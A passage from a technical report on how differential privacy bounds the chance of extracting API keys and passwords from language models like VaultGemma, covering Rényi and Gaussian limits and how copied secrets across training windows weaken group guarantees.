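For an exact match with a random key, κ is 2⁻¹²⁸, and this is the earlier limit without the δ. DP-SGD does not satisfy the definition with δ = 0, however, so Balle and colleagues also proved a version for Rényi differential privacy. Instead of limiting the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities directly, Rényi differential privacy limits an average of the ratio raised to a power α, where α is greater than 1. If P and Q are the distributions of the finished model with and without the example, the Rényi divergence is

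D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q

If this is at most d_α for all neighbouring datasets, then

Pr[success] ≤ (κ · e^(d_α))^((α − 1)/α)

The formula has no δ, but its exponent is slightly below 1, which makes a small probability somewhat larger. The formula holds for every α, so one can calculate d_α for several values of α and use whichever gives the lowest limit.

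Stock and colleagues apply the same inequality to language models and count in bits. For a secret with b bits, and so a baseline probability of 2⁻ᵇ, the attacker's chance after training is at most 2 to the power of −(b − L), where

L = min over α of [ d_α · (α − 1)/(α · ln 2) + b/α ]

The leakage L is the largest number of bits by which training can reduce the difficulty of guessing the secret. As the secret's length b grows, the secret can leak more bits in total but a smaller share of its bits, and the limit on its extraction never gets worse.

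For VaultGemma's noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, d₇ is about 0.012. A 128-bit key then leaks at most about 18 bits, leaving about 110, and the limit on extraction falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻³³. For the password with a baseline of one in 10,000, the limit falls from 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. These figures assume exact random sampling, whereas VaultGemma's training truncated oversized batches. A strict proof for the real run would need a small allowance for this, which for the key could easily exceed 10⁻³³. Even so, most of the one-in-9-billion risk in the first table comes from summarising the run with a single pair of numbers.

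### How close the limits are to real attacks

Hayes and colleagues found a tighter limit for DP-SGD by working directly with the noise. In the worst case, the target example adds a signal of size 1 in a random fraction q of the steps and nothing in the others, and every step also has noise of standard deviation σ. The attacker sees the resulting list of numbers. Let μ be the distribution of this list with the target in the data, and ν the distribution without it. The team's limit on success is the blow-up function

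B_κ(μ, ν) = the largest μ(E) over all events E with ν(E) ≤ κ

It is the highest probability that an event can have with the target included, among events that would have probability at most κ without the target.

An attack on image classifiers came very close to the theoretical limit on its success rate. The attacker saw all the noisy gradients and had to identify which of ten candidate images was in the training data, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each example entered 1% of the batches, against a limit of about 20%. When each example entered 99% of the batches, it succeeded about 32% of the time, against a limit of about 35%. These runs have the same ε and δ but clearly different risks, and the limit derived from ε and δ alone, about 98%, is nearly useless for both.

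Hayes and colleagues estimate the blow-up function by simulation, which works for ten candidates but is infeasible for a key. The method draws samples from ν and keeps the fraction κ that looks most like μ. When κ is 2⁻¹²⁸, the method would need more than 2¹²⁸ samples to keep even one. Ganesh and colleagues had a related problem computing blow-up functions numerically, so they used a less exact formula based on the average privacy loss. The Rényi formula avoids this problem because it needs only a short sum.

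Kulynych and colleagues show that the success of several kinds of attack is at most 1 − f(p), where f describes the best possible membership inference attack. For each rate of false alarms, f gives the lowest rate of missed members that any attacker can achieve. An (ε, δ) pair gives a rather loose f, and modern privacy accountants can calculate a much tighter one for DP-SGD. They also applied their method to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. In the worst case, a standard analysis allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, while theirs allows 52.

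Stock and colleagues first tested their formula on a very simple language model that learned one random ten-digit number. They trained it 10,000 times at various noise levels, and the measured leakage was close to the limit. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with a made-up credit card number of 16 random digits. Without noise, the model gave the number a probability of 67%. With noise, leakage was negligible until they sampled the planted sentence more often than ordinary text. Even when they sampled it up to 280 times as often, the weakest noise they tried prevented full recovery. The GPT-2 result covers only one prompt and one attack, so the theorem is the better reason to trust the protection.

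### The attacker's prior

All these limits depend on the baseline probability, which somebody has to estimate. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), an analysis of differential privacy's guarantees against practical attackers, points out that reconstruction limits may mean little on their own because they depend so heavily on the data distribution and the definition of success. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive limits on the average error of a reconstructed image, which requires estimating from samples how unpredictable images are. They note that limits on the chance of near-exact recovery suit secrets better, since a partly correct key is usually useless.

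Machine-generated keys are an unusually favourable case, because the people who run the issuing service know how it generates them. If the messaging service uses a sound random number generator, the prior is uniform and κ is 2⁻¹²⁸ by design. A faulty generator seeded with the time of day in seconds could produce only 86,400 different keys. The limit at ε = 2 would then be about one in 11,700, even though the keys would look just as random.

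The baseline is much harder to choose for passwords. Treating an eight-character password as a random string drawn from the 95 keyboard characters gives a baseline of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a limit of δ. Bonneau's estimate of 10 bits for common online guessing gives a baseline of about one in 1,000 and a limit of 0.7%, which is tens of millions of times higher than δ. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a company could make its risk look small by choosing too low a baseline, and they want the choice to be made openly and justified.

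An attacker may also start with a short list, such as ten stolen keys, and want to know which one belongs to the developer's account. The baseline is then 10%, and the simple limit at ε = 2 is 74%. This weakness is unavoidable, because Balle and colleagues proved that any training procedure that protects strongly enough against exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidates must satisfy ordinary differential privacy with a correspondingly small ε. A large ε is therefore enough only when the attacker starts with many possibilities, none very likely.

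The attacker in these theorems knows all the other training data, and real attackers usually know much less. Balle and colleagues suggest that one might therefore not need to be very cautious about κ, though they leave open how to trade one assumption against the other. For a secret in code, the other data can matter a great deal. Stock and colleagues assume that it contains no information about the secret, but note that this can fail because, for example, a model that has seen "dog drinks water" may find "cat drinks milk" more likely. A team that names its passwords after its servers creates the same problem. The assumption is safe for a random key while the key stays in one window, but once somebody pastes it into a second file, p is no longer 2⁻¹²⁸.

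## How many training examples a copied secret occupies

Once a second window contains the messaging key, the limits for a single window no longer protect it. Only group privacy still applies, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of privacy units containing the secret, k, increases.

Counting the files on GitHub that contain a secret is not enough to work out k. Programmers make some of the copies, and the people who prepare the training data can multiply them by sampling the same file several times or cutting it into overlapping windows, so even a key that no programmer copied can end up in several privacy units.

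### Sampling, packing and cutting

Google drew VaultGemma's training data from many datasets and weighted them differently because they varied in quality. *VaultGemma* reports that a single document could enter the mixture up to seven times, although documents from most of the sources entered fewer than three times. Google then packed the documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, joining short documents and splitting long ones. Each of these sequences is one privacy unit, so a configuration file that exists only once on GitHub could occupy seven units. The technical report does not identify the most heavily sampled sources, so an outsider with a key in one public file cannot tell whether k is 1 or 7.

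Packing also sets unit boundaries independently of file boundaries. The developer's config.yaml is short and probably shares its window with unrelated documents, so removing the window would remove them too. In a longer file, a boundary can split the key. If the key is 32 tokens long and the boundaries fall at random, this happens about 3% of the time. A single copy then occupies two units, and removing one leaves part of the key in the data.

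*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, explains that the way a team divides text into examples largely determines the privacy unit, because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient. A change in packing or context length can therefore change what the guarantee means. For example, splitting Wikipedia articles into paragraphs makes the dataset look larger, so a given ε is easier to reach, but the guarantee then covers single paragraphs instead of whole articles. The guide calls comparisons of results across different text units largely meaningless, and adds that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the unit.

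Overlapping windows raise k further. Catal and colleagues fine-tuned their code models on 1,346 Python files from 25 repositories, about 1,900 tokens per file on average. They removed exact and near duplicates, then trained with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens and "a stride of 256". Programmers use the word stride in two ways, and the paper does not say which it means:

- If the stride is the step from the start of one window to the start of the next, a token well inside a long file falls in four windows.
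- If the stride is the overlap between neighbouring windows, a new window starts every 768 tokens and each token falls in one or two.

On either reading, the overlap brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed. The guarantee protects each window, although the team describes it as protecting each individual code snippet. On the first reading, a line of code in one window may also appear in three others.

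### Three files and 24 examples

Suppose that three files containing the messaging key reach a company's training data: the developer's configuration file, the one in the library, and the blogger's tutorial. The company samples each file twice, much as Google did with some documents, and cuts it into 1,024-token windows that start every 256 tokens. If the key is well inside each file, then

k = 3 files × 2 samplings × 4 windows = 24

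More generally, k is the number of times the company sampled each file multiplied by the number of windows in that file that contain the key, summed over all files. It depends on details that a company might not think worth publishing. If the windows overlapped by 256 tokens instead of starting 256 tokens apart, k would be between 6 and 12. If each of the three files fit in one window, as a real config.yaml might well do, k would be 6.

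Training usually uses the same example more than once, but this does not add to k, because the reported ε covers every appearance of that example. Catal and colleagues trained for six passes, so each window entered about six batches on average. Their ε covers all of those appearances, but not the appearances of another window containing the same text. If Google sampled a short file seven times for VaultGemma, the seven resulting windows entered about 29 batches in total, roughly four each, and the ε of 2 covers the appearances of only one window.

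Google could have got the same 29 appearances by keeping one copy of the file and sampling it seven times as often. The model would have been trained on the key just as often, but the privacy accountant would have had to use the higher sampling rate for that file and would have returned a larger ε. Whether the repetition shows up in ε or in k therefore depends partly on how the dataset represents it, which is a good reason to ask for both.

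The choice of unit also changes k. The table assumes that the three files belong to three different people and repositories, that the company samples each file twice, and that each file yields one snippet containing the key.

| Privacy unit | What removing one unit takes out | Units that contain the key |
|---|---|---|
| Window, starting every 256 tokens | One stretch of 1,024 tokens, most of which neighbouring windows repeat | 24 |
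| Window, without overlap | One stretch of 1,024 tokens | 6, or slightly more if a boundary splits the key |
| Snippet | One function or completion, in some definitions without its prompt | 6 |
| File, with all its samplings | One file and every window cut from it | 3 |
| Repository | Every file in one project | 3 |
| Author | Everything one person wrote, in any project | 3 |
| Secret | The key, wherever it occurs | 1 |

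The counts of files, repositories and authors are equal here only because each person has a single file with the key. If the developer had also pasted the key into a test script in the same project, the repository unit would cover both files. If the second file were in a different project, only the author unit would cover both. None of these units would also cover the blogger's tutorial, because someone else wrote it and keeps it elsewhere.

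Larger units are also harder to train with. Ponomareva and colleagues say private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs tens of thousands of units. Catal and colleagues' data would provide a few thousand units if each were a window, but only 25 if each were a repository.

### Snippets and prompts

Companies often fine-tune code models on pairs of a prompt describing a task and a snippet that performs it. In *PrivCode*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use DP-SGD to train a small model on such pairs, generate synthetic code with that model, and then train a larger model on the synthetic code without adding noise. Their privacy unit is the snippet. They treat the prompt as public because, they argue, prompts are mostly general descriptions and the private details are in the code.

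This division is less clear in code completion, where the prompt is the start of the code, including the function's signature and a comment describing what it should do. If the developer wrote a function for sending messages and put the key in the signature as a default value, the key would be in the prompt and would remain there if the snippet were removed. PrivCode also reuses the original prompts, paired with synthetic code, to train the larger model. A key in a prompt could therefore enter a training run that has no differential privacy.

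*PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption because real prompts may contain fragments of code, details about the user or descriptions of internal tasks. Its unit is one prompt together with its code, truncated to a maximum length. If a user pastes config.yaml into a prompt and the answer repeats the key, removing one unit removes both copies. But if ten users paste the same file, k is still 10.

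PrivCode considers whether related pieces of text weaken the guarantee. It argues that code snippets are shorter and more modular than long passages of prose, which should reduce the effect in practice, and that differential privacy holds regardless of the structure inside a record. The second argument is correct. If one snippet contains the messaging key five times, DP-SGD still clips one gradient for the whole snippet, so k is 1.

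But the argument covers only what happens inside a snippet. When two snippets contain the key, each has its own gradient, and clipping limits each gradient separately, so both can push the model towards the same 32 characters. Cutting a project into shorter snippets spreads related lines across more of them, so a key that three functions use might be in one longer window but three snippets. *PrivCode++* acknowledges that such sequences are correlated and says that treating each one as a separate record is practical and standard in the field. That is a fair description of the practice, but it gives no reason to expect a secret to stay in one record.

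Definitions of differential privacy also vary in whether two datasets differ by removing one unit, blanking it out, or replacing it with something else. VaultGemma's accounting is based on blanking out a window. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that removal and blanking mean roughly the same at a given ε, while a guarantee against replacement is about twice as strong, since a replacement is a removal and an addition. The PrivCode paper mentions both removal and replacement in its definition, so a reader comparing its ε with VaultGemma's could be off by a factor of about two, apart from the difference in units.

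### Files with several owners

Using authors as the privacy unit requires a rule for deciding whose data each file is. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with emails. It attributes each email to the sender and all the recipients, instead of only to the sender as is usual, because an email can contain a recipient's private information. For example, if Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery, removing everything Bob sent would leave that information in the data.

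Their definition, fixed-graph differential privacy, compares two datasets in which the same people are attached to the same emails. The text of every email attached to one person may differ in any way, while all other emails stay the same. Someone with access to the model should learn nearly the same thing whichever dataset it was trained on. The guarantee therefore covers a secret that appears in every email Bob sent or received. It treats the list of which people are attached to which emails as fixed, so it does not formally hide that Bob had an account. A stronger definition would compare datasets with and without Bob and his emails, but the researchers know of no method for it that would scale even to modest models.

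To satisfy their definition, they first choose a subset in which nobody owns more than a set number of examples, and then train on it with DP-SGD. Finding the largest such subset would be easy if each example had one owner, but with several owners it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The team instead goes through the examples, starting with those that have the fewest owners, and keeps each one unless one of its owners has already reached the limit.

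They tried this on the abstracts of 1.9 million scientific papers, attributing each abstract to all its authors. With a limit of three abstracts per author, the rule kept 475,831, about 99% as many as the best possible selection but only around a quarter of the data. Some versions of the method then repeat examples to enlarge the training set, and each repeat counts towards the owners' limits. VaultGemma's guarantee instead treats each repeat as a new unit and sets no limit on how many units a document can fill. A collection the size of public code would need the selection to be spread over many machines, and *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) proposes a way to do this.

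For code, the commit history could identify a file's owners. A fork of the developer's repository keeps the record of who wrote each file, so a company could attribute the forked config.yaml to both the developer and the person who forked it. Removing the developer's data would then remove the key from the forks too. Pasting leaves no such record, so the blogger's tutorial lists only the blogger as its author, and its metadata doesn't link it to the developer who would be billed for the key's use. Ganesh and colleagues assume that ownership information is readily available, as it is for emails, and say that their approach may not suit data where it isn't.

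### Making the secret the unit

Brown and colleagues argue that private information in language can't be divided by record or by person. In their main example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's, including the custody question, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it. Removing the entire conversation between Alice and Bob leaves the one between Bob and Charlie. No clear boundary separates the text that reveals the secret from the text that doesn't, and there is no list of the people who know it.

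Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that information becomes less private as more people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing anything. A company may give its credit card number to hundreds of employees and still not want outsiders to have it. A secret can still matter however many training examples contain it, but the guarantee for a group of k examples weakens as k grows. Brown and colleagues would ideally like "secret-level" differential privacy, in which adding or removing a secret everywhere makes little difference to the model. They note that somebody would then have to find every secret and decide where it begins and ends, which ordinary differential privacy does not require.

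The point about edges applies much less to an API key, because a search can find every exact copy of the messaging key. The search would miss a key that a program stores in two halves or in another encoding, but recognising those cases is much easier than working out that a question about custody refers to a divorce. The point about sharing applies in full. A key that a whole team uses is shared much like the company credit card, and it may appear in as many repositories as the team has projects.

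Ponomareva and colleagues accept much of the criticism and consider secret-level privacy unrealistic at present, but they argue that an imperfect unit can still be useful. If a person has two accounts and the unit is an account, that person's effective ε might rise from 1 to 2, but not become infinite. If a family's medical secret appears in five users' data, group privacy still gives it some protection. They recommend choosing the unit based on the data's sensitivity and the likelihood of an attack, and generally prefer a whole user to anything smaller. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* likewise says that user-level privacy would be the better choice where the data maps clearly to users. However, Ponomareva and colleagues concede that when many people share the same secret document, a user-level guarantee is not fundamentally stronger than one for single examples.

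Brown and colleagues accept that user-level privacy works when a person's secrets appear only in text that person wrote, such as a search history. So the two sides agree on the principle and differ mainly over how often secrets stay within a unit.

For emails, the evidence supports Brown and colleagues. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) used 13 secrets, each 10 to 40 tokens long, from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Even after deduplication, each secret appeared in more than one training example, and in 0.07% to 3% of all examples. In a set of 10,000 emails, k would be between 7 and 300. Dividing the emails by user would not have solved this problem either, because an email can have several recipients and quote text somebody else wrote.

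The problem is smaller for keys in code, since few of the secrets in the GitHub scan by Meli, McNiece and Reaves had spread beyond one owner. For the most copied single-owner secret, k would be at least 5,502 if the unit were the file, but only 1 if it were the owner. The scan covered only GitHub, so it would have missed copies in the tutorials and forum posts from elsewhere on the web that general training collections also include. When a secret has spread to several owners, as the messaging key has, k is at least 2 even under a guarantee that covers everything one person owns.

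## What can be proved when a secret appears in several training examples

Suppose seven windows of the training data contain the messaging key, as could happen if a company sampled one short configuration file seven times. If one window is deleted, a model may still learn the key from the other six, and differential privacy only ensures that the seventh makes little difference. If an attack extracts the key 90% of the time from a model trained on six copies, the guarantee at ε = 2 requires it to succeed between about 12% and 99% of the time with seven. A 90% success rate with all seven copies would therefore satisfy the guarantee.

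The limit for a single copy was small because the comparison model had never seen the key, so the baseline probability p was 2⁻¹²⁸. When the key appears in several examples, that baseline applies only if all of them are removed, but the definition covers removing only one. In their work on the trading company's code, Ganesh and colleagues instead compare datasets in which every example containing a secret changes at once, and they note that a secret which appears more often needs more noise. If the model was trained with an ordinary per-example guarantee, covering all the copies requires applying the definition once for each copy, which gives group privacy.

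### Removing the copies one at a time

Let Pⱼ be the chance that a particular attack outputs the key when j windows contain it, so that P₀ is the baseline p. Datasets with j and j − 1 copies are neighbours, and therefore

Pⱼ ≤ e^ε · Pⱼ₋₁ + δ

For one copy this is the limit already derived. For two copies, substituting the first limit into the second gives

P₂ ≤ e^ε (e^ε · p + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p + δ(1 + e^ε)

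Each further copy multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k copies the δ terms form a geometric series, which sums to

Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, give the same conversion and warn that its δ can become too large even for groups of moderate size. Setting P₀ to 2⁻¹²⁸ assumes that the k windows include every copy of the key. If the company missed a copy, P₀ is the chance of extracting the key with that copy still in the data, which is no longer 2⁻¹²⁸.

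The table applies the formula at VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. "None" means that the result is above 100%.

| Windows containing the secret | Limit for a random 128-bit key | Limit for a password guessed one time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.07% |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 30% |
| 7 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| 10 | 0.8% | None |
| 12 | 46% | None |
| 13 | None | None |

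Applying the inequality instead to the attack's chance of failure, for the last copy only, gives bounds of 93% for the key at 13 copies and 90% for the password at five, which are of little use to the owner of the secret.

The password loses its protection because e^(kε) multiplies a baseline that is not very small. For the key, that product is still only about 10⁻²⁸ at 12 copies, and the whole 46% limit comes from δ. A 256-bit key would therefore lose its limit at the same number of copies. Keeping the limit at one in a billion for 24 copies would require a δ of about 10⁻²⁹ at the same ε.

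The guarantee is weaker for smaller training runs. Catal and colleagues set δ to one divided by a few thousand windows, and at their largest ε, 10, the formula already exceeds 100% with two copies of the secret.

### The same calculation for Gaussian noise

The conversion uses only ε and δ, which omit much about how training adds noise. Suppose a procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to a single number before publishing it, and each copy of the secret raises that number by at most μ. The published number then follows N(0, 1) without the secret and, at worst, N(kμ, 1) with k copies.

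*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) generalises this case. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if using its output to tell two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as using one draw to tell N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1). The paper proves that the parameter becomes kμ for datasets that differ in k examples.

The limit on extraction follows from asking which event gains most from the shift. Among events that have probability p under N(0, 1), it is the event that the number exceeds a high threshold. Moving the distribution up by kμ brings it closer to the threshold, and the probability of exceeding it becomes

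Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the messaging key, Φ⁻¹(2⁻¹²⁸) is about −13.06, so the threshold is 13 standard deviations away. For a password that an attacker guesses one time in a million, it is 4.75 standard deviations away. With μ = 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Copies | Random 128-bit key | Password guessed one time in a million |
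|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.001% |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 26 | 48% | Over 99.9% |

The number of copies a random secret can have and still be protected grows roughly with the square root of its length in bits, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly.

The conversion from ε and δ misses nearly all of this protection. A procedure with μ = 0.5 satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶. With these values, the group formula gives no limit for the key once there are seven or more copies. For the same procedure and seven copies, the Gaussian formula gives a limit of about 6 × 10⁻²².

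*Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. If a key is copied into ten training examples and the per-example guarantee is μ = 0.5, the guarantee for all ten copies together is μ = 5. At that level, an attacker who already had the key could tell almost without error whether it was in the training data. An attacker who did not have the key would still recover it less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

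DP-SGD with random sampling is not exactly Gaussian, because at each step a window usually contributes nothing and occasionally contributes its whole clipped gradient. The paper proves a central limit theorem showing that the combined effect of many small steps approaches the Gaussian case, but the theorem allows an additive error. If that error were one in a million, the theorem could not be used to prove any limit below one in a million, and the limits for keys are far smaller. The approximation can also fail to account for the rare batch that contains several copies of the secret.

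### Counting the copies in each batch

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, avoids the approximation by keeping track of these batches. If each window enters a batch independently with probability q, the number J of copies in one batch follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[J = j] = C(k, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of k. Each clipped gradient has length at most C, the clipping limit, so j copies together shift the sum by at most j times C. Measured in units of the clipping limit, the attacker's task in one step is at worst to distinguish

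N(0, σ²) from the mixture Σⱼ Pr[J = j] · N(j, σ²)

The accountant computes the privacy loss distribution for this pair, combines it across the T steps, and finds ε for the chosen δ.

With VaultGemma's sampling rate and 24 windows containing the key, 99.9% of batches contain no copy. The copies appear about 98 times over the whole run, and there is less than a 5% chance that even one batch contains two or more. The mixture takes into account how many copies a batch is likely to contain, while the simple conversion assumes that removing each of the 24 copies could have the worst effect that ε and δ permit.

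Ganesh tested the method with settings from a common image benchmark (2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶). ε grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, even where it had reached about 50. The older method applied a slightly looser version of the group formula to the ε for one example, and its results grew exponentially over the same range. For σ = 1 and groups of nine or more, the implementation of that method in TensorFlow Privacy, a widely used library, returned an infinite ε because a group δ of 10⁻⁶ required a single-example δ too small for its arithmetic. For a group of nine, the new accountant gave a finite value, close to nine times the ε for one example.

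With an ε of 50, the limit on the probability of extracting a random 128-bit key is practically δ, or one in a million, because 2⁻¹²⁸ multiplied by e⁵⁰ is only about 10⁻¹⁷. For a password with a baseline of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives a number above 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the probability of extraction at all.

Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, also derive tight group limits from the details of the sampling, and these too improve on the classic results. Jiang and colleagues give a formula that needs no numerical accountant. For a group of m, it bounds the Rényi divergence of one step by

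(1/(α − 1)) · log Σⱼ C(m, j) · (1 − q)^(m−j) · q^j · exp(α(α − 1)j²/(2σ²))

In experiments that included training image classifiers, the new formula often required less than a tenth of the noise that an older Rényi conversion did. The older conversion rounds the group size up to a power of two and triples the divergence with every doubling. But the new formula works best when the noise is large compared with the group size. With VaultGemma's settings, a single copy and α = 2, it gives a total divergence of about 54 over the run, while the exact calculation gives 0.002. A company that trains with little noise and a tiny sampling rate would do better with Ganesh's method.

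### Limits for VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* reports an ε for one window and none for groups, but its published settings are enough to calculate a much better group limit than the simple conversion. The calculation separates out the few training runs in which some batch contains unusually many copies. For 24 copies, the chance that any of the 100,000 batches contains six or more is at most

100,000 × C(24, 6) × q⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷

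This part of the calculation simply assumes that the attack succeeds in all those runs. For the others, the Rényi argument from the single-copy case applies with α = 2, and limits the chance of success to √(p · M), where

M = ( Σ Pr[J = i] · Pr[J = j] · e^(ij/σ²) )^T

and the sum runs over values of i and j from 0 to 5. M comes to about 4, which makes the square root about 10⁻¹⁹ for the key. The two parts together give a limit of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The other rows below come from the same calculation, with the cut-off at whatever number of copies gives the lowest limit.

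| Copies | Key, from ε and δ alone | Key, from the sampling and noise | Password guessed one time in 10,000, from the sampling and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2% |
| 24 | None | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.9% |
| 48 | None | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 14% |
| 100 | None | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | None |

The first table's limit of 13 copies is therefore a limit of one method of proof. Under these settings, the messaging key in the earlier three-file example, which has 24 copies, would still have strong proven protection. A guessable password would have some proven protection, but not enough to rely on.

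These figures, like the single-copy ones, depend on the assumption of exact random sampling. The allowance for truncated batches could be larger than the smallest numbers in the table. The figures also depend on a complete count of the copies, which an outsider cannot make.

### When the copies pull the same way

Ganesh shows that the mixture accounting cannot be improved without further assumptions, because there is a case that reaches its limit exactly. In this case, the model has a single parameter. Every ordinary example has a gradient of zero, and each of the k sensitive examples always has a gradient of the maximum length clipping allows, in the same direction. The attacker sees the model after every step, and any change in the parameter that is not noise comes from the sensitive examples.

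Real copies of a key differ from this worst case. The window with the developer's config.yaml and the one with the blogger's tutorial share the 32-character key, but the rest of their text is different, so their gradients point in partly different directions. The surrounding text also uses up some of the clipping limit. Once the model predicts the key well, the key contributes little to any window's gradient. Repeated samplings of one short file come closer to the worst case, since identical windows have identical gradients at the same step.

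The attacker also usually sees only the finished model. Ganesh conjectures that, for general neural networks, keeping the intermediate models secret improves the guarantee only marginally, if at all. The known proofs of an improvement rely on extra assumptions, such as a convex loss, that language models do not satisfy.

A rough comparison of sizes shows how many copies it takes for their combined pull to stand out from the noise. Suppose all k copies pull in one direction with full force throughout. Each enters about qT batches and contributes at most C each time, so the expected total is at most

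k · q · T · C

The noise in that direction is a sum of T independent draws, each with standard deviation σC. Independent draws partly cancel, and their sum has standard deviation

σ · C · √T

At VaultGemma's estimated sampling rate of about 1 in 24,500, one copy of the secret contributes about 4C in total over the 100,000 steps, while the noise is about 194C. Seven copies contribute 29C and 24 contribute 98C. The contribution equals the noise at about 48 copies.

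This is an illustration, not a bound, because gradients change as the model learns and the optimiser does more than add them up. An attacker who could examine each step separately might also detect the copies more easily than the total suggests. A pull as strong as the noise doesn't mean that the model can reproduce the key, since the proven limit for a random key is still 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at 48 copies.

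The comparison explains why copying undermines a guarantee that handles single examples well. The secret's pull grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the noise stays the same. With one window per file and perfect alignment, the secret that Meli and colleagues found in 5,502 files would have a pull about 115 times the noise. DP-SGD cannot distinguish such a key from a common import statement, which a useful code model has to learn from the same kind of repetition.

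### Shuffled training

Much training software shuffles the whole dataset for each pass and cuts it into fixed-size batches, rather than sampling each example independently. For this kind of training, van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*, found a group guarantee that weakens more slowly as the number of copies grows. For g copies and E passes over the data, their Gaussian parameter is √(gE)/σ, so four times as many copies only double it.

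Their clearest square-root result is for batch clipping, which clips the combined update from a batch instead of each example's gradient. This puts the same limit on a batch's influence however many copies it contains. Each batch gets independent noise, so the Gaussian privacy parameters for batches containing copies combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

The paper includes a disclaimer that it does not improve on existing work, although its result appears to solve the problem of copied secrets. Its proof assumes a stronger attacker than the usual analysis does, and so loses much of the protection that comes from the attacker not knowing which batch contains an example. With σ = 1 and 20 passes, the formula gives a parameter of about 4.5 for a single copy, well above the value of 3 that *Gaussian Differential Privacy* calls basically non-private. Because the parameter is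 already this high for one copy, its slow growth with further copies does not help a secret that has few copies.

Shuffling is also a problem for ordinary DP-SGD, because many teams shuffle their data but report an ε calculated for independent sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for one pass of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶. At σ = 0.5, independent sampling gives an ε below 1.96, but the true value for shuffling is above 10.99. The gap arises partly because, when batches have a fixed size, the other examples can reveal which batch contains the one the attacker is looking for.

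An error like this compounds when a secret is copied. For five copies, the simple conversion multiplies the baseline by about 18,000 if ε is 1.96 and by about 10²⁴ if ε is 10.99. VaultGemma avoids the mismatch because its training sampled windows at random and its accounting matches that sampling method.

### Accounting for individual examples

Standard accounting assumes that every example's gradient always reaches the clipping limit. Many gradients are shorter and add less privacy loss. For plain Gaussian noise without sampling, the loss from a step is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient half as long adds a quarter of the loss. If windows containing secrets typically had short gradients, the group limits above would be more pessimistic than necessary.

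Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, show how to use the actual gradient lengths without losing the guarantee. An example's gradient depends on the current model, which depends on the noise in all earlier steps, so its privacy losses can't be known in advance. They prove that the Rényi privacy losses still add up in the ordinary way as long as the total never exceeds a fixed limit. Their filter keeps a running total for each example and stops using an example when the next step would take its total over the limit.

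Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated an individual ε for each example in several image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the estimates ranged from 1.0 to the worst-case value of 7.8, which about 35% of the examples reached. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, only about 3% reached the worst-case value. Examples that the model predicted badly tended to have a higher ε, and the correlation between ε and the logarithm of the final loss was above 0.9 on every dataset.

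A random key in a single window is about as hard to predict as text can be. If the same pattern holds for language models, which Yu and colleagues did not test, the window containing the key would probably be among those that reach the worst case. Individual accounting would then help ordinary code much more than it helps secrets.

Copies make the individual ε misleading. Once a model has learned the key from many windows, it predicts the key well in all of them, and the key adds little to each gradient. The individual ε of each window would then fall because the model had memorised the key. The low value would be correct, since removing one copy would make little difference by then, but it would not protect the key's owner.

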